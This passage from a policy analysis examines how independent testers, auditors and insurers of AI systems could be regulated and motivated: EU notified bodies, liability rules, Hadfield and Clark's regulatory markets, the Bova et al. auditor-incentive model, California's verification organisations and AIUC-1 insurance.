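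The EU responded with stricter rules for medical devices, including surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years. But only about 20 notified bodies had qualified when these took effect in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. The EU later had to give manufacturers of existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. Governments that want strict accreditation for AI testers should start training inspectors and testers well before testing becomes compulsory.

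### What the AI Act requires of notified bodies

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies too, and its rules for them have applied since 2 August 2025. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must employ enough experts, protect confidential information and carry liability insurance, unless a government accepts the liability. National authorities can suspend or withdraw its status.

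These conditions are stricter than anything that currently binds testers of frontier models. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers and Accenture's resale of Claude would be hard to reconcile with them. But general-purpose models do not need a notified body's approval, and most high-risk uses, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, do not need it either, because providers may assess these themselves. Approval by a notified body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

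The EU AI Act originally required providers of high-risk systems to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

The AI Act seems to reflect only some of the lessons of the PIP breast implant scandal. A notified body that approves a provider's quality system must audit it periodically and can inspect the provider's premises and data, but the Act does not expressly require surprise visits. Providers can also usually choose any qualified notified body in the EU, so the market still rewards the bodies they prefer.

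### Lawsuits against testers

A hospital that relies on a public test report usually has no contract with the tester, which makes the tester hard to sue. In 1931, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless mistake could otherwise expose accountants to claims of any size from any number of people. American states have since adopted different rules, and some let people sue if the accountant knew they would rely on the report.

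The hospital would also have to prove that a competent tester would have found the fault, that the fault existed in the version tested, and that it caused the loss. This could be difficult because developers often change their models. But even a weak case can raise p, because a court may order the tester to hand over its emails and drafts.

If testers faced much broader liability, some would probably stop publishing. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act removed an exemption protecting credit rating agencies from being sued as experts over ratings in the official documents for new securities. The agencies then refused to let issuers use their ratings there. SEC rules required ratings for some securities backed by loans, so issuers could not sell those securities publicly, and within days the SEC had to stop enforcing the requirement. Testers of frontier AI systems would have similar power to resist,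 since developers couldn't easily replace them.

Capping damages for honest mistakes could keep testers in the market, but a low cap would weaken their incentive to be careful. If a tester would lose $2.5 million of future business by failing a client, and one false pass in ten is discovered, a $10 million cap is too low because the expected penalty is only $1 million. If inspections raised the discovery rate to 28%, the expected penalty would be $2.8 million and the cap would be just high enough. Damages for deliberately false reports should not be capped.

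Small testers can't pay large damages. Suppose a false pass leads to an award of $30 million against a tester worth $10 million. The victims receive a third of the award and the tester goes out of business. If the tester is insured for the full amount and pays the first $1 million itself, the victims receive everything, but the tester loses only $1 million, plus any lost clients and higher premiums. Compulsory insurance is therefore good for victims but can make testers less careful. The insurer has to make up for this by inspecting testers' work, charging careless testers more or refusing to cover them.

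### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by future Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes a larger role for private testers. In a *regulatory market*, the government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulator decides how to check its clients, and the government checks whether those clients achieve the required outcomes.

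*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that existing AI rules suffer from a "technical deficit" because they rarely specify how a system must perform. They tend to require companies to assess risks without defining an acceptable level of risk. Canadian toy rules, by contrast, state that a doll's fabric fails if it catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then spreads five inches within seven seconds. A Chinese standard for generative AI is an exception among AI rules, since it requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones.

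Industry bodies could write more detailed standards, but Hadfield and Clark think this would leave a "democratic deficit". Engineers can agree on the size of a screw thread without consulting the public, but what counts as unfair treatment is a political choice. In their proposal, elected governments make such choices and private regulators compete to find the best ways to enforce them. These regulators would take over some of the safety testing that developers do now. They would answer both to the governments that license them and to the developers that pay them.

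One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Competition made New York's garages slightly more lenient even though they too held state licences. Europe's notified bodies have had the same problem. In 2012 reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerous hip implant and found a notified body willing to approve it.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* argues that private regulators could compete on price and speed but not on quality, meaning how well they achieve public goals. The government would set the same goals for all of them and could revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed them, so a regulator could not win customers by accepting more risk.

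That reply is convincing only for harms that governments can measure fairly soon, such as the number of loan applicants wrongly rejected each year. Suppose instead that a government wants each developer to have at most a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, but a lenient regulator lets its ten clients each run a 3% yearly chance. There is still a 40% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in three years, compared with 74% for ten clients of a regulator that meets the target. The government could therefore learn little from a clean record about which regulator was lenient, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of regulation. For such risks, the government would have to repeat some of the private regulators' tests itself.

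### Paying for audits without knowing their quality

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad ones. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the government sets the payments. Each auditor chooses between careful work, which has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company in the main example, and careless work, which never catches one. Careful work costs more, and AI companies don't pay enough extra to cover the difference.

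In the model, companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that destroys its gains. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Each company either always does the safety work, never does it, or does it only when its auditor is careful. Auditors and companies tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

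Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize only if they avoid disaster. Both would be better off being safe if the risk of disaster is above 33%, because 1.5 × (1 − risk) is then less than 1. But each fears that its rival will win, so without careful auditors both stay unsafe unless the risk is above about 78%. Careful auditing can do the most good between these two levels, in the "dilemma zone".

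The table shows what an auditor earns in this zone when companies adjust their behaviour to the auditor's quality. The extra cost of careful work is 1 and the government's payment is 1.2.

| How the government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| The same payment to everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Payment only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to everyone, returned if an unsafe company escapes detection | 0.2 | 0 |

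If every auditor receives the same payment, careless ones keep the money they save on testing. Paying auditors only when they catch unsafe companies also fails, because companies behave safely when they see a careful auditor. That auditor then catches nothing and earns nothing for preventing the danger, so it stops investing in good tests and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues call payments made only for catches "adversarial incentives", or "bounty incentives" in the 2023 version of the paper.

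They prefer the arrangement in the last row, which they call "vigilant incentives". A careful auditor keeps its payment even if it finds nothing wrong, while a careless one must return it if the government discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. Careful work is then the better choice as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being careful. If careless auditors also caught some unsafe companies, the payment would have to be larger. With a 50% detection rate, it would need to be at least 1.33 times the extra cost.

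This is a good argument against judging testers by how many faults they report, and it also answers the argument for cutting the PCAOB's budget when deficiencies fall. Bova and colleagues add that bounties would tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent faults. They don't object to bounties developers offer for finding flaws in their own products, because the developers mainly want to fix the flaws. But they warn regulators against punishing companies for the results.

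The main difficulty is that the government has to discover what the auditor missed, and the model assumes it always does. If it discovered only one missed case in ten, a careless auditor would keep its payment 90% of the time. Careful work would then be more profitable only if the payment were more than ten times the extra cost of that work, or over $5 million for an audit where the extra cost is $500,000. A payment of $600,000 would be enough if the government also fined the auditor $4.5 million for each missed case it discovered. But auditors might not join a scheme in which a single mistake could bankrupt them, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

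The model cannot settle the argument over leniency either, because it does not cover how auditors compete for clients. Companies in the model respond to the auditor they get, whereas a real developer could look for a careless one. The payments also worked less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, which is a concern for frontier AI because it has even fewer companies.

Bova and colleagues also find that private auditors balance reducing risk against slowing down harmless work better than a government regulator does. Private auditors stop investing when they can't change companies' behaviour, which limits unnecessary regulation where risks are low. But a government regulator with the same skill prevented more unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, and unnecessary regulation mattered much less in the model when AI could do great harm to outsiders. Such harm is the usual worry about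 frontier AI, so the case for leaving the work to private auditors is weaker there.

### California's verification organisations

California has adopted a mild version of licensing. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating AI auditors as *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

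Applicants will have to show their qualifications and explain their methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but its pay may not depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

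The law raises L, because an IVO could lose a designation that customers value, but it raises p much less. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require anyone to inspect the IVO's audits or repeat its tests. The agency would therefore have to rely largely on complaints, which did not work well for New York City's law on hiring tools. The agency could fix this by making IVOs agree to regular inspections as a condition of designation.

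Designation is also voluntary. No developer has to hire an IVO, and auditors can work without the title. A developer that wants a lenient report can choose a tester that never applied for designation. The rules will matter more if insurers and large customers accept only reports from IVOs.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill that offered developers a much larger reward, because certification could have helped protect them in lawsuits over harm. A certificate that saved a developer $100 million in expected damages would have given it a strong reason to find a lenient certifier, much as the legal privileges attached to credit ratings made a high rating more valuable. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide it, so a good audit can help a developer, but not enough to make it worth paying for a lenient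 one.

The agency must also decide which financial ties are acceptable. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigation relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The law's limits on payment do not mention free computing power, so the agency should cover it in its detailed criteria.

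Virginia legislators seem to have replaced a licensing system for IVOs with a study. LegiList's *SB 384* (2026) describes the licensing system and records that the bill became law in April 2026, but the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists the measure under the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, an advisory body. California therefore probably has the only state designation scheme so far.

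### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which helps fund AVERI, has built a business on insurers' interest in accurate tests. It combines a safety standard for AI agents (AIUC-1), audits against that standard, and insurance. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee.

In February 2026 AIUC arranged what it called the first insurance policy for an AI agent, for the voice company ElevenLabs. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers leaked data and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements, and that traditional insurers back it. AIUC's standard has about 50 requirements and is modeled partly on Moody's credit ratings. Moody's is a mixed example because the companies it rates pay for the ratings.

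On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering that they described as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Accountants carry out the SOC 2 part, which examines how a company protects its systems and data. They must follow their profession's rules on independence, and other firms periodically review their work. The technical tests in AIUC-1 cover what SOC 2 leaves out, such as whether someone can trick an agent into giving away customers' data.

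AIUC accredits the auditors that test against its standard. The first was Schellman (2026), which Desai runs. Sensiba, another accounting and consulting firm, has provisional accreditation. AIUC needs enough auditors to sell certificates widely, which gives it a reason to loosen its requirements for accreditation. But bad audits would lead to claims and discourage other insurers from working with AIUC, so it also has a reason to be strict.

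Which of these reasons is stronger depends on who pays the claims. Suppose AIUC earned $80,000 in fees and commission from each certified customer. If other insurers paid all the claims, AIUC would gain from certifying almost anyone, at least until those insurers noticed. If AIUC paid a quarter of each $5 million claim, a customer with a 2% chance of a claim would cost it $25,000 on average and still be profitable to certify. A customer with an 8% chance would cost it $100,000, so AIUC would do better to refuse. AIUC should therefore publish how much of the risk it keeps. It could also let an outside body accredit its auditors.

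Large customers have some influence over the standard too. KPMG announced in August 2026 that one of its AI systems had earned the certificate and that it would join the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 corporate security leaders that helps shape the standard. Rajiv Dattani, AIUC's co-founder, said the arrangement could also lead to "a broader assurance relationship". KPMG might therefore help write a standard that it has to meet itself and could earn fees for auditing others against. Its experience is useful, but people with no certificate or audit to sell should have the final say over the requirements.

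### Whether insurers can price a catastrophe

Insurers are good at pricing losses that are frequent and unrelated. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. It also learns quickly if it has set the price too low. But if all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, one fault could affect them all at once. The average yearly cost might still be $10 million, but the insurer would face a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion loss, which could bankrupt it even after decades without one.

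Past data are of little use in pricing insurance against very rare losses. Suppose the yearly chance of a $50 billion AI disaster is either 0.1% or 1%. A fair yearly premium would be $50 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. Ten years without a disaster would barely help an insurer tell which probability is right, since the chance of such a run is 99% in the first case and 90% in the second. The insurer would have to rely on tests of the models, and therefore on the testers whose work it was supposed to check.

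Insurers also cap their payouts. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, the insurer loses the same amount whether a failure costs $50 million or $50 billion. It will pay for tests that prevent ordinary failures but has little reason to fund a search for the worst ones. AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs fits this pattern because it covers losses that insurers can learn to price, such as those from leaked data and bad advice.

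Many insurers avoid even those. AgentInsured (2026) reports that Berkley, Great American and Chubb have filed exclusions for AI losses, while HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. HSB's history is encouraging. It began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, whose engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and it became known for preventing explosions as well as paying for them. That precedent may not carry over to AI, because boilers exploded often enough for engineers to learn the causes.

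Cyber insurance is a closer and less encouraging parallel. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that cyber insurance had improved companies' security less than people had hoped. AI insurers could make the same mistake by accepting certificates without checking the quality of the audits. AgentInsured says that outside validation against a recognised standard already speeds up applications for cover, which rewards companies for having a certificate even if the audit was poor.

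The nuclear industry's insurance scheme is one model for covering larger losses. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each operator can lose money if another is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings can affect what operators pay for insurance.

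The six companies in the White House accord could form a similar pool. If they agreed to share losses of up to $12 billion equally, a disaster at one could cost each of the others $2 billion, so each would have reason to insist on strict testers for its rivals. The companies would have to give inspectors access to their secrets while keeping those secrets from competitors. Like the nuclear pool, this one would need a limit, and someone else would bear any losses above it. The government would still need its own inspectors for that part of the risk, because no insurer would have money at stake.
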